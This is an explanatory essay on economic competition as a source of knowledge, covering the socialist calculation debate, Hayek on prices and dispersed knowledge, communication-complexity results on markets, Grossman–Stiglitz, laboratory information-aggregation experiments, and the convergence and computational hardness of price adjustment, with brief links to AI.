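# Economic competition as a source of knowledge, and what it means for artificial intelligence

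## What it means to say that competition produces knowledge

Economic competition is rivalry between people or firms for something that not all of them can have, such as a customer, a contract or a shipment of copper. Economists mostly study it as a way of settling who gets which goods and at what price. A smaller tradition, which owes most to the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), holds that people also learn things through competition that they would not otherwise have known, such as how cheaply a factory can make a chair or whether anyone wants it.

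The idea that competition produces knowledge took shape in the socialist calculation debate. From 1920 to the mid-1940s, economists argued over whether a central planner, a single authority that sets outputs or prices for a whole economy, could do without markets. Most later claims about markets and knowledge go back to this debate.

### The calculation debate, 1920 to 1945

Ludwig von Mises, an economist at the Austrian Chamber of Commerce, began the socialist calculation debate. Social Democrats had come to power in Vienna after the First World War, and the planner Otto Neurath was campaigning for an economy without money that would calculate in physical quantities. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that people in a socialist commonwealth could still trade their rations, such as five cigarettes for a cigar, and could use money to do it. But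 the community would own every mine, factory and machine, so nobody could buy or sell them and they would have no prices. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, set out the argument in three steps: without private property in the means of production there is no market for them, without that market there are no prices that reflect their scarcity, and without such prices nobody can compare the costs of different ways of producing.

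Mises's example was a railway. A new line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. A private company can express the savings and the inputs in money and subtract one from the other. The planners have two lists of unlike things and no way to subtract. They may know that they prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but they cannot work out which of the many workable ways of producing the wine wastes least.

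Mises argued that planners could not value goods simply by counting hours of labour. In his example, two goods, P and Q, use a raw material that takes one hour of labour per unit to obtain. P needs eight hours of direct labour and two units of the material, while Q needs nine hours and one unit. Each takes ten hours in total, so a planner who counts hours would value them equally. But P uses twice as much of the material, and if nature supplies only a little of it, P is the more expensive good, a difference that counting hours leaves out.

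Mises allowed some exceptions. The head of a self-sufficient household can survey all of its production and judge it directly, and an economy in which nothing ever changed could keep repeating what had worked before. His argument therefore depends on the economy being complex and changing. He makes a good case that planners would lack a common measure of cost, but this doesn't establish how much waste would follow, and his examples don't fully support his conclusion that socialism abolishes rational economy.

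In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936) gave the best-known reply to Mises. He accepted that planners need prices but argued that they could get them without a market in factories. Households would spend their incomes as they liked. A Central Planning Board would set prices for machines and materials. Managers of state firms would treat those prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then correct its prices by trial and error, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus. Economists call this process price adjustment, or *tâtonnement* (French for "groping").

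For a while Lange seemed to have won. Boettke and colleagues quote the American economist Robert Heilbroner, a student in the 1930s, who remembered being persuaded that the board need only watch the stocks in its warehouses. In the same article, written in 1990 as the Soviet bloc was collapsing, Heilbroner announced that Mises had been right after all. (Cheap computing and AI have since brought the planners' case back.)

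Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if one person had all the facts about resources, techniques and wants, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. Economists already knew, he wrote, that in the solution the rate at which one input can replace another must be the same in all their uses. To see why, suppose one workshop can replace a kilo of tin with two kilos of zinc without loss, while a second would need four. If the first gives the second a kilo of tin for three kilos of zinc, both are better off. Such gains run out only when the two rates are equal.

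Hayek objected that nobody ever has all the facts, including everyday ones. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows which flat will fall vacant next week, and a manager knows which machine stands idle on Thursdays. A planning office that works from statistics must lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek took planning for granted, since everyone plans and competition is planning by many separate people. For him the issue was whether it is easier to bring all this local knowledge to one authority or to give each person on the spot the little extra information they need to fit their plans in with everyone else's.

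Prices supply the little that people need to know about events elsewhere, as Hayek showed with the example of tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so manufacturers have a reason to use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, so users of the substitutes economise too, as do users of the substitutes' substitutes. Few of these people know why tin became scarcer, or need to. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he noted that the mechanism works less well as prices become more rigid.

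The essay mentions Lange only for the statue, and the tin example does not refute him. If a board saw its stocks of tin falling and raised the price, manufacturers would economise much as they would in a market, and would know just as little about the cause. Hayek's example of the shipper is harder for Lange to answer, because half-empty voyages are too varied and short-lived for any board to list and price, and the ship has sailed before the board meets. A second difficulty, which the 1945 essay only touches on, is that Lange wanted managers to choose the cheapest method of production and assumed they would know what it was.

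### What the model of perfect competition leaves out

Hayek had already considered how people come to know such things in a 1936 address on equilibrium, reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (Hayek, 1948). Equilibrium is the state in which, at current prices, everyone's plans fit together and supply equals demand. Hayek emphasized the plans. Suppose brickmakers and plumbers are preparing to build a certain number of houses, and families are saving to buy a certain number. If the numbers match, everyone may be able to carry out their plans. If they don't, someone will be disappointed, whatever the weather or the state of technology. Saying that an economy is in equilibrium therefore means that people have correct expectations about one another.

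The claim that markets tend towards equilibrium is therefore a claim about learning. It says that people's expectations become more accurate as they trade, which could be false. Hayek thought economists had hidden this problem by assuming a perfect market, in which everyone hears of every event at once and equilibrium follows by definition. He admitted that he could not solve it himself, and said economists were still "pretty much in the dark" about when and how people learn.

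Hayek, in *The Meaning of Competition*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in May 1946, turned the same complaint on the textbook model of perfect competition. The model has three conditions:

- Many small buyers and sellers trade an identical good, and none of them can noticeably move its price.
- Anyone may enter the market, and nothing else holds back the movement of prices and resources.
- Everyone has complete knowledge of the relevant facts.

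The model of perfect competition assumes that sellers already know the lowest cost at which anyone can make the good, what customers want, and what they will pay. In business, firms find these things out by competing. A manufacturer, for example, discovers that a lower cost is possible when a rival undercuts him. Hayek took Samuel Johnson's definition of competition, trying to gain what somebody else is trying to gain at the same time, and concluded that perfect competition leaves a seller none of the usual ways of doing this. Advertising is pointless when everyone knows everything, a seller can't undercut a price that is already as low as it can go, and improving the product would make it a different product.

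His examples were grocers, hotels and doctors. No two doctors are alike, so by the textbook standard competition between them is imperfect. But patients have no better way to find out who will treat them well than doctors' competition for a good reputation. The grain market comes close to the textbook ideal, and competitors have little to do in it because nearly everyone already knows how to grow grain and what it is for.

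Hayek also objected to how economists used the model to grade real markets. Suppose a firm's unique skill lets it cut the cost of an article by 50 percent, from 100 to 50, and the price by 25 percent, from 100 to 75 (the percentages are Hayek's). By the textbook ideal this is a failure, because the price is well above cost. Hayek counted the buyers' saving of 25 as a gain, and also the firm's margin of 25, because it represents resources that are now free for other uses. He argued that real markets should be compared with what would happen without competition, for example if an authority licensed the producers or fixed the prices.

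Hayek's criticism of the model seems right, because a model that assumes complete knowledge from the start cannot explain where knowledge comes from. His argument is weaker as evidence for competition. He offered no measurements, and he compared competition with a market in which the state has suppressed it, which even weak competition might outperform. He returned to the theme in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, whose title gave the view its usual name.

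### Knowledge, know-how and information

"Knowledge" covers several things in this literature. *Dispersed knowledge* is knowledge relevant to economic decisions that is spread among many people, none of whom has all of it. The shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer is an example. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words or data, such as a baker's ability to tell from the feel of the dough that it has risen enough. The two often occur together, but they pose different problems for a planner. Faster reporting helps with the steamer because the shipper could report the empty hold if somebody asked in time and gave him a reason to answer honestly. The baker could be willing to report but unable to write down anything useful, so faster reporting helps only after *codification*, which means turning know-how into a form that people can store, copy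 and transfer.

Here, *information* means a signal that reduces someone's uncertainty, and *knowledge* means something that can guide action. When the price of tin doubles, a canning company gets the information that tin has become scarcer relative to other things. To respond, the company also needs knowledge, such as how to make a can with a thinner coating or which foods will keep in glass. Hayek used the two words interchangeably, and it is easy to go from the modest claim that prices inform people to the much larger claim that markets contain knowledge without noticing the difference.

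### Five separate claims

The sentence "competition produces knowledge" can mean at least five things, and writers on both sides tend to argue for one and conclude another.

1. **Markets transmit information.** Through prices, people adjust to facts they have never heard of. This is the tin example.
2. **Markets compute allocations.** The raising and lowering of prices arrives at a good answer to the problem of who should use what. Lange believed this of price adjustment, and thought a board could do it too.
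3. **Markets reward accurate beliefs.** People who judge the future better than others make money at their expense, and so have a reason to find out the truth. When trading combines many people's private information into one price or forecast, economists speak of *information aggregation*.
4. **Markets discover new facts.** Rivalry brings out costs, products and wants that nobody knew of beforehand. This is the claim of the 1946 lecture.
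5. **Markets select what works.** Some firms or traders grow at the expense of others because they earn more, a process economists call *market selection*, and their methods spread with them.

Any of these claims can be true where the others are false. A rise in the price of tin can rightly lead every user to use less of it even if the economy's prices never settle near equilibrium, so a market can transmit information without solving the allocation problem. Lange's board, if it worked as designed, would allocate resources well among the techniques its managers already had, even if nobody ever found a new one. A private bet between two farmers on the size of the harvest rewards the better forecaster but passes no information to anyone else. An inventor can find a cheaper process and go bankrupt after every rival copies it, so competition can uncover a fact without rewarding the person who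 found it.

Selection fits the word "knowledge" least well. A bakery may drive out its neighbours because of a kitchen habit that no one, including the owner, has noticed. Useful know-how then spreads, though nobody could say what it is. Or the bakery may win because its owner is the mayor's brother and gets favourable treatment. Firms grow when they earn more, but whether they earn more by serving customers better depends on the market and the laws that govern it.

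Different evidence therefore bears on each claim. For example, a betting market that works well does not prove that rivalry leads to inventions, and a wasteful merger does not show that prices fail to convey information about a shortage.

The same claims now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), which use some terms of their own. An *AI model* is a program that gets its abilities mainly from training rather than from rules written by programmers. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers to fit examples or to score better on tasks. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as writing software, buying or selling, over many steps towards a goal. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

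## How prices pass on information that no one person has

A price is what a buyer must give up to get one more unit of something. In the tin example, a higher price was enough to make people use less tin, whatever the cause of the shortage. Hayek added that even a planner who knew every fact about an economy would need numbers like prices. The planner could not reconsider the whole economy each time a machine broke down, so he would give each resource a number reflecting its importance and compare those numbers.

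A price also gives people a reason to act. Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, describes Hayek's price as both a message and a motivation. A manufacturer could ignore a government bulletin announcing that tin was scarce and lose nothing, but would have to pay more to keep using the same amount of tin after its price rose.

### What a price leaves out

Some decisions depend on the cause of a shortage. A canning company should probably wait if a tin mine has flooded and will reopen in a month, but it should redesign its cans if the ore has run out. Today's price may be the same in both cases. The price of tin for delivery next year would help the company tell the two cases apart, if enough people trade tin that far ahead.

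Prices also leave out costs that fall on people outside the trade, such as the harm from a smelter's smoke. Bowles extends the point to jobs and loans. An employer cannot fully observe how hard someone works, and a bank cannot fully observe how carefully a borrower uses the money, so contracts don't cover effort or care, and neither has a price. He notes that owners and managers therefore face the same lack of information inside their own firms that Hayek raised as an objection to central planning.

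People use prices in two ways. A canning company treats the price of tin only as a cost. An investor who sees a mining company's shares fall may also treat the price as evidence, and conclude that somebody knows of trouble at the mine. Hayek's examples are mostly about prices as costs, and economists have proved a version of his claim for that use, but prices pass on information less well when people treat them as evidence.

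### Counting the messages

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed comparing economic systems by the size of the messages they need. Imagine an auctioneer who announces a list of prices and a list of who gets what. Each person looks only at their own part of the second list, and accepts it if they can't afford anything they would like better at those prices. If everyone accepts, the allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Hurwicz's measure is how many separate numbers the announcement must contain.

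In an economy with 100 people and ten goods, one of which serves as money, the auctioneer announces nine prices. Each person's trades can be described with nine numbers, because the tenth follows from their budget. The last person's trades follow from everyone else's, so the total is 9 + (99 × 9), or 900 numbers. A planner who asked for people's full preferences would need to know how each person ranks every possible combination of the ten goods, which in general no finite list of numbers can describe.

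Hurwicz proved that in a textbook economy no other method can confirm that an allocation is efficient with fewer numbers than the price method, as did Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter. The proof assumes that goods can be divided as finely as people like, and that people like a mixture of two things at least as well as the extremes. It also has to exclude codes that pack two numbers into one. For example, someone could alternate the digits of 27 and 85 to make 2875, and so appear to halve the length of the message. But if the listener hears 2900, an error of less than one percent, the 27 turns into 20. Mount and Reiter excluded such codes by allowing only methods that meet a continuity condition.

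The result gives Hayek's "economy of knowledge" an exact meaning. It covers less than he claimed, though, because it measures only the information people need to check an answer the auctioneer already has. It doesn't address how anyone would find that answer.

### Cases in which no short message will do

Many goods cannot be divided, and their value to a buyer often depends on what else the buyer gets. For example, a telephone company may want radio licences for two neighbouring regions but have little use for just one. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) studied how much people must communicate to allocate such goods to those who value them most.

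A mathematical proof shows that any method that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it, even if no one thinks of the method as a market. For example, suppose Anna would pay up to 300,000 for a flat and Ben up to 200,000, so Anna should have it. From what they have said so far, Anna's limit could be as low as 240,000 and Ben's as high as 250,000. Each speaks only for themselves, so both could be true at once, and then Ben should have the flat. To establish that Anna should have it, they must say enough to show that her lowest possible limit is at or above his highest. Any number between those two is a price at which Anna would buy and Ben would not.

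With one flat, this is a single number. With several licences, a price for each licence may not be enough, because two licences can be worth more together than separately. The procedure may then need a price for every combination of licences, and perhaps different prices for different bidders. Thirty licences have more than a billion combinations. Nisan and Segal showed that for any list of combination prices, there are preferences for which only that list works. So in the worst case, people must communicate at least as much as if one bidder had written out their preferences in full.

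Settling for less than the best allocation doesn't reduce the communication needed by much. The crudest approach is to sell all the items as one lot to the highest bidder. Any method that guarantees a larger share of the possible gains than this needs a number of messages that grows exponentially with the number of items. This holds for planners as well as markets, even if everyone answers honestly.

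If the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a buyer want less of another, then one price per item is enough, and people can find those prices with a manageable amount of communication. If the items are identical, an exact answer still takes as many numbers as there are items, but people can get very close with far less communication.

These results concern what can be guaranteed, and most shoppers do not have billions of combinations in mind. Still, the results qualify Hayek's argument. Prices keep communication brief when one price per item is enough, which depends on the goods and on what people want.

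### Reporting once, or answering back

In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) turned Hayek's choice between one central authority and many separate planners into a mathematical comparison of two systems. In the first, everybody sends a single report to a centre, which then decides. In the second, people send messages over several rounds and can respond to what has happened so far.

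Suppose 10,000 people each want one item out of 10,000. All of them would be happy with any of the same 100 popular items, and 9,900 of them would each also be happy with one odd item that nobody else wants. Everyone can be satisfied if those 9,900 take their odd items and the other 100 people take the popular ones. But nobody knows which of their acceptable items other people want. If each person picks one acceptable item at random and reports it to a central planner, only about 98 of the 9,900 will name their odd item. Everyone else will name one of the 100 popular items, so the planner can satisfy only about 200 people.

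Now suppose the centre puts a small price on every item that somebody has taken, and lets those still without one try again. They each ask for the cheapest item they would accept, which for nearly all of them is the odd one. After a few more rounds, almost everyone is satisfied. Each person learns from the prices which items others are competing for, which was the one thing they didn't know.

Dobzinski and colleagues proved that the difference is general. If *n* people each send one short report, there are cases in which the centre can satisfy only about 1 in √*n* of those it could have satisfied with full information, even when people choose at random what to report. Without randomness, it does worse. An auction much like the one above can get arbitrarily close to the best result, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Even a few rounds help. With 10,000 people,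 and ignoring constant factors, one round gets within a factor of 100 of the best result and three rounds get within a factor of 10. They found a similar gap for buyers who want combinations of items, as long as a combination is never worth more than the sum of its parts.

The centre could also do well in one round if everyone sent a complete list of the items they would accept. Dobzinski and colleagues quote Hurwicz as saying that a command system needs a much larger language but finishes after two exchanges, while price adjustment may go on for a long time. For simple problems, the single report can take less communication. Nisan and Segal compare two ways of selling one object. With ten bidders, and bids accurate to one part in a thousand, a rising-price auction may need 10,000 yes-or-no answers, while sealed bids carry the same information in the equivalent of about 100.

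Dobzinski and colleagues prove that interaction is valuable, and they present their theorems as support for Hayek. The theorems do support him against a planner who collects reports once and then issues orders. They do not distinguish a market from the planning Lange proposed, in which a board also interacts with the economy by repeatedly correcting its prices. Dobzinski and colleagues concede in a footnote that this kind of planning can essentially simulate a market.

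The case for markets over Lange's board has to rest on what the theorems leave out. The theorems assume that people already know what they want and follow the rules honestly. A state manager who exaggerates what his factory needs may lose nothing, while a firm that buys too much loses its own money. But this advantage is practical rather than logical, since a planner could in principle copy any rewards a market offers.

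### Why prices cannot reveal everything

In all these models people have their information from the start. A shipper may learn of a half-empty steamer through his work, but a survey of an ore deposit costs money, and whoever pays for it needs a way to earn the money back. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this need to recover the cost limits how much a price can reveal.

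"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" describes a market where traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. The return on the risky asset is *u* = θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ in advance by paying a cost *c*, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which pushes up the price, so uninformed traders can learn something about θ from the price. They can't learn everything, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, which economists call noise. A high price may mean that θ is high or only that the supply is small.

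As more traders pay for the information, the price follows θ more closely, and those who haven't paid get more of the benefit for free. People stop switching when both groups expect to do equally well, after allowing for the cost. With *a* for the traders' dislike of risk, this happens when

e^(2*ac*) = Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | θ).

The top of the fraction is how uncertain the return remains for someone who sees only the price, and the bottom is how uncertain it remains for someone who has paid. The gap between them has to be just large enough to be worth the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz then solve for how informative the price is, measured by ρ², the squared correlation between the price and θ:

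ρ² = 1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*.

Here *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so it is high when most of what affects the return is knowable. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.1, ρ² is about 0.78. If the cost of information doubles, ρ² drops to about 0.51. Cheaper research, for example by AI traders, would raise ρ². The formula applies when some traders pay for the information and others don't.

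Noise does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More noise makes θ harder to read from the price, but that makes knowing θ more profitable, so more traders pay to learn it.

Without noise, if information is cheap enough, no number of informed traders is stable. If anyone is informed, the price reveals θ completely, so each informed trader would do better to stop paying for information and infer θ from the price. If nobody is informed, the price reveals nothing, so someone would gain by buying the information. As noise becomes very small, trade also almost stops, because the traders have nearly the same beliefs and little reason to trade with one another.

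Grossman and Stiglitz could prove all this only for a special case, with normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk, but the basic argument doesn't depend on those details. Economists who believed that prices reflect all available information knew that free information was sufficient for this. Grossman and Stiglitz replied that it is also necessary, and that, as Hayek had argued, markets matter mainly because information is costly. Prices can pass on costly information only imperfectly, because the people who find it must be able to profit from it before everyone else learns it.

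### Private clues in laboratory markets

In a real market, nobody can tell how much of the traders' private information the price reflects, because nobody knows everything the traders knew. In a laboratory market, the experimenter gives the traders their information and can therefore compare the price with it. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, were the first to use this method to test whether a price can combine clues that are useless separately.

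The experimenters ran eleven markets with students in Chicago, California and Ahmedabad, with eight or twelve traders in each. The traders bought and sold certificates by calling out bids and offers. At the end of each period, each certificate paid a dividend that depended on which of three states, x, y or z, had come up. If it was x, for example, the experimenters told half the traders "not y" and the other half "not z". No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together if they had been allowed to talk.

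Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how a price could combine what different traders know. Suppose a certificate pays 50 in state x, 240 in y and 490 in z, and each state is equally likely. A trader who knows "not y" expects it to pay 270, one who knows "not z" expects 145, and one who knows "not x" expects 365. So if nobody will buy at prices between 270 and 365, nobody knows "not x". The state must then be x, and the certificate is worth 50.

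This is hard for students in a noisy room, but it seemed to work in some of the markets. In one market with these dividends and slightly different odds, Plott and Sunder recorded average prices of 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489 in the last five periods. The correct values were 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490.

In that market the certificate paid every trader the same amount, but when it paid different traders different amounts, the price failed to combine their clues. In one such market, prices drifted upwards and then stayed at about the same level whatever the state, ending an average of 134 francs (the laboratory currency) away from the correct values. This was probably because traders did not know one another's dividends, so they could not tell whether a high bid came from someone with a good clue or someone who earned a larger dividend. Prices were much more accurate when Plott and Sunder kept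 the different dividends but issued a separate certificate for each state, which paid only if that state came up. A bid for one of these certificates at least shows that the bidder thinks its state is possible.

The successes came from only five markets, two with separate certificates and three with equal dividends. They still helped persuade companies to set up prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of future events. When Corgnet and colleagues repeated the five markets with 144 students and four times as much data, they could not reproduce the result. In one of the original markets, the x certificate was worth 230 when the state was x, and its average price was 215 by the last such period. In the repeat, the average price was 98. Two periods later the state was z, so the x certificate was worthless, but people still paid 78 for it.

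*When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the replication, adds a set of markets that had both helpful features at once, with a separate certificate for each state and the same dividends for everyone. In these markets, prices did reliably combine the clues. This fits the idea that traders can learn from a price when they can tell why others are buying. In most real markets they can't, since people buy shares or tin for all sorts of reasons. That isn't a problem for a tin user who only wants to know what tin costs, but it makes it harder for someone to work out what other people know.

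Where both features are present, prices can combine clues even from people who never meet. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, put traders with one clue in one market and traders with the other clue in a second, and let neither group see the other's prices. The only link was a group of intermediaries who had no clues but could trade in both markets. This is close to a direct test of Hayek's idea that a whole economy can act as one market because people's limited fields of vision overlap. After traders had some practice, prices in both markets moved towards the correct values, whether there were six intermediaries or only two for every eight informed traders. With two, the informed traders relied more on bids and offers that had not led to a trade. The intermediaries earned more than the informed traders when there were two of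 them, but about the same when there were six, because they competed away most of their advantage.

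## How price adjustment solves an allocation problem

Hurwicz's count of messages applies to an auctioneer who already has the right prices and only needs people to confirm them. Finding those prices is a separate problem, and the standard solution is the trial and error that Lange wanted his board to use. It is simple enough to write as an algorithm, a fixed step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into an output.

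In a 2017 essay, *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm*, Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi interpret the market Hayek described as a system for processing information. They admire the idea but argue that Hayek's case for leaving markets largely unregulated doesn't follow from it. An algorithm can give a poor answer or never finish, so its performance on a given kind of problem has to be worked out separately.

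### Two buyers, bread and cloth

Suppose ten loaves and five cloths are for sale. Buyer A has 60 to spend and spends two thirds of it on bread, whatever the prices. Buyer B has 40 and spends a quarter of it on bread. Both spend the rest on cloth. Together they spend 40 + 10 = 50 on bread and 20 + 30 = 50 on cloth. At a price of 50/10 = 5, buyers want exactly as much bread as there is, so the bread market clears. The cloth market clears at 50/5 = 10. A gets 8 loaves and 2 cloths, and B gets 2 loaves and 3 cloths.

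Anyone who knew the budgets and shares could find these prices by division. Price adjustment needs only the stock of bread and the number of loaves people ask for at the current price. The update rule might be to raise the price by 0.20 for every loaf the shop is short, and lower it by 0.20 for every loaf left over. Starting from a price of 4, this happens:

| Round | Price of bread | Loaves wanted | Shortage |
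|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.72 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4.84 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.91 | 10.2 | 0.2 |

The first change closes half the gap to 5, and each later one closes a little over 40 percent of what remains. But if the price moves by 1.50 per loaf instead, it goes from 4 to 7.75, then to 2.43, then to about 18.3, and never settles.

The final allocation meets the condition that Hayek thought economists already understood, that everyone should be willing to swap one good for another at the same rate. For buyers who spend fixed shares of their money, the value of a little more of a good is proportional to its share of their spending divided by the amount they have. A's values are (2/3)/8 = 1/12 for bread and (1/3)/2 = 1/6 for cloth, and B's are 1/8 and 1/4. Both therefore value a cloth at two loaves, which matches the price ratio, and have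 nothing left to gain by trading with each other.

The procedure relies on honest answers, but Hurwicz showed in 1972 that people can have a reason not to give them, as Sunder (2023) points out in *The importance of structural rationality*. Suppose A pretends to want to spend only half of the 60 on bread. Spending on bread drops to 40 and spending on cloth rises to 60, so the prices settle at 4 and 12. A now gets 7.5 loaves and 2.5 cloths, which is half a loaf less and half a cloth more than before. Since A values a cloth at two loaves, A is better off. B is worse off, with half a cloth less and half a loaf more. Lying helps A because A is such a large part of the market, whereas one buyer among thousands would barely move the price.

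### What the prices maximise

The bread and cloth market is an example of a Fisher market, in which buyers arrive with fixed budgets and the supply of goods is also fixed. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved, in a paper about racetrack betting, that the equilibrium of such a market also solves a maximisation problem. Write *b* for a buyer's budget and *u* for the buyer's utility, a number that measures how well off the goods make them. The equilibrium allocation is the one that makes

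Σ *b* ln *u*

as large as possible, given the goods available. The result holds if doubling everything a buyer gets also doubles their utility, and if buyers like mixtures at least as well as extremes.

In the example, suppose A gets *x* loaves and B gets the other 10 − *x*. The part of the sum that depends on bread is 40 ln *x* + 10 ln(10 − *x*), where 40 and 10 are what A and B spend on bread. It is largest when 40/*x* = 10/(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 8, the same as in the market. At that point, extra bread for A adds to the sum at a rate of 40/8 = 5 per loaf, which is the price of bread. The same calculation for cloth gives A two cloths and a price of 10.

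So the market in this example does maximise something, but it weights each buyer by their budget. If A and B swapped budgets and kept their tastes, B would get 3.6 loaves instead of 2. Whether that is a better use of the bread depends on who ought to have the money, which the maximisation cannot determine because it takes the budgets as given.

There is a matching problem in prices, which mathematicians call the dual. For bread, it is to find the price *p* that makes

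10*p* − 50 ln *p*

as small as possible. The slope of this curve is 10 − 50/*p*, or the loaves available minus the loaves wanted. At a price of 4 the slope is −2.5, so the way down is towards a higher price, and the steepness equals the shortage. Raising the price in proportion to the shortage is therefore the same as taking a step downhill in proportion to the slope. This method is called gradient descent, and developers use versions of it to train AI models. The curve for bread has only one low point, so small enough steps always lead there.

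*Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) credits Cheung and colleagues with noticing in 2013 that gradient descent on this dual is the price adjustment the French economist Léon Walras proposed in the 1870s. *Convergence of Tâtonnement in Fisher Markets* (2014) gives the dual and its slope for a class of markets with an Eisenberg–Gale maximum. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2021) builds a second maximisation problem from what buyers must spend to reach a given level of utility, and proves that the slope of its dual is again supply minus demand.

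Price adjustment is harder to analyze when buyers have very simple tastes. Suppose a buyer always counts one large loaf as equal to two small ones. She spends everything on whichever is better value, so a tiny change in price can move her whole budget from one to the other. For a long time nobody knew whether prices would converge in this case. Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, proved that if the price steps are small, prices quickly get close to equilibrium, to within a margin that depends on the size of the steps.

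### An economy in which prices never settle

Outside a Fisher market, people get their money by selling things, so a price change also changes how much they can spend. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that this can keep prices moving forever.

His three goods could be bread, butter and jam. One person owns all the bread and wants equal amounts of bread and butter. A second owns the butter and wants equal amounts of butter and jam, and a third owns the jam and wants equal amounts of jam and bread. If all three prices are equal, each person sells half of what they own and buys half of the next person's stock, and all three markets clear. But if bread starts out more expensive than the other two, its owner is richer and asks for more butter, so the price of butter rises. The butter owner is then richer and asks for more jam, which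 raises the price of jam, and the jam owner in turn asks for more bread. The high price keeps passing from one good to the next, so prices never settle.

In Scarf's proof, each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good, which keeps both the sum of the squares of the three prices and their product constant. If the prices are scaled so that their squares add up to 3, each price is 1 at equilibrium, and their product is 1. Prices that start at 1.2, 1 and about 0.75 have a product of 0.9, and because that product never changes, they can never reach equilibrium.

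People who insist on fixed proportions are an extreme case, but Scarf also found examples of instability in which people were more flexible, and concluded that it is probably fairly common. Economists did know that prices converge if there are only two goods, or if all goods are gross substitutes. The second condition is close to the one under which Nisan and Segal found that one price per item is enough. Bread and butter don't meet it, because people who eat them together want less butter when bread gets more expensive.

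Scarf suggested three ways to interpret his examples. The instability might be real, and might even explain part of the business cycle. The adjustment rule might be a wrong description of how prices move. Or goods in real economies might not depend on each other in the ways his examples assume.

The rule for adjusting prices may be partly to blame for the instability. Kumar and Shubik (2004), in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, found that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one rule and stable under another. But a rule that works in every economy needs a lot of information. *The Dynamics of Pure Market Exchange* (2012) cites a result by the mathematician Donald Saari that such a rule must use almost complete knowledge of how demand for each good responds to the price of every other. With 1,000 goods, that is about a million numbers, which undermines the advantage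 Hayek saw in prices, that they let people coordinate with little information.

### Why sensible buyers do not guarantee sensible totals

Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu made it harder to dismiss Scarf's economy as a curiosity. A single sensible shopper is fairly predictable. If she picks one basket when she could have afforded another, she won't pick the second when she could afford the first. A crowd of such shoppers need not behave like one big shopper, though many economic models assume it does.

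The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that a crowd of sensible people can produce almost any pattern of total excess demand (demand minus supply), as long as no price comes too close to zero. The pattern has to meet only a few weak conditions. Excess demand must change continuously with prices, it must stay the same if every price doubles, and the value of all the shortages must equal the value of all the surpluses. So many patterns are possible because prices change incomes. When bread gets more expensive, people who buy all their bread may want less of it, but bakers are richer and may want more, so total demand can rise or fall.

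Economists therefore cannot prove that prices settle down merely by assuming that each person chooses sensibly. But the proofs use invented people whose tastes and possessions are chosen to fit the required pattern, so the theorem shows that economies where prices don't settle down are possible, not that they are common. There is little evidence about how common they are. *The Dynamics of Pure Market Exchange* even says that economists know nothing systematic about how prices in these models would move in realistic settings.

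### How hard an equilibrium is to find

Even if price adjustment fails to find the equilibrium, a cleverer procedure might. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used a fixed-point theorem in 1954 to prove that equilibrium prices exist under fairly general conditions. The best-known fixed-point theorem implies that however smoothly someone stirs a cup of coffee, at least one point of the coffee ends up where it began. The theorem guarantees that this point exists but gives no quick way to find it.

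Computer scientists put this kind of search in a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Solving one is like looking for a dead end in a huge building whose rooms are joined by one-way corridors, with at most one corridor into each room and one out. A visitor starts in a room that has a way out but no way in. If she keeps walking, she must reach a dead end, because the number of rooms is finite and no room has a second way in that would let her return to it. But if each room has a label of 100 binary digits, she may pass through about 10³⁰ rooms first, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every building.

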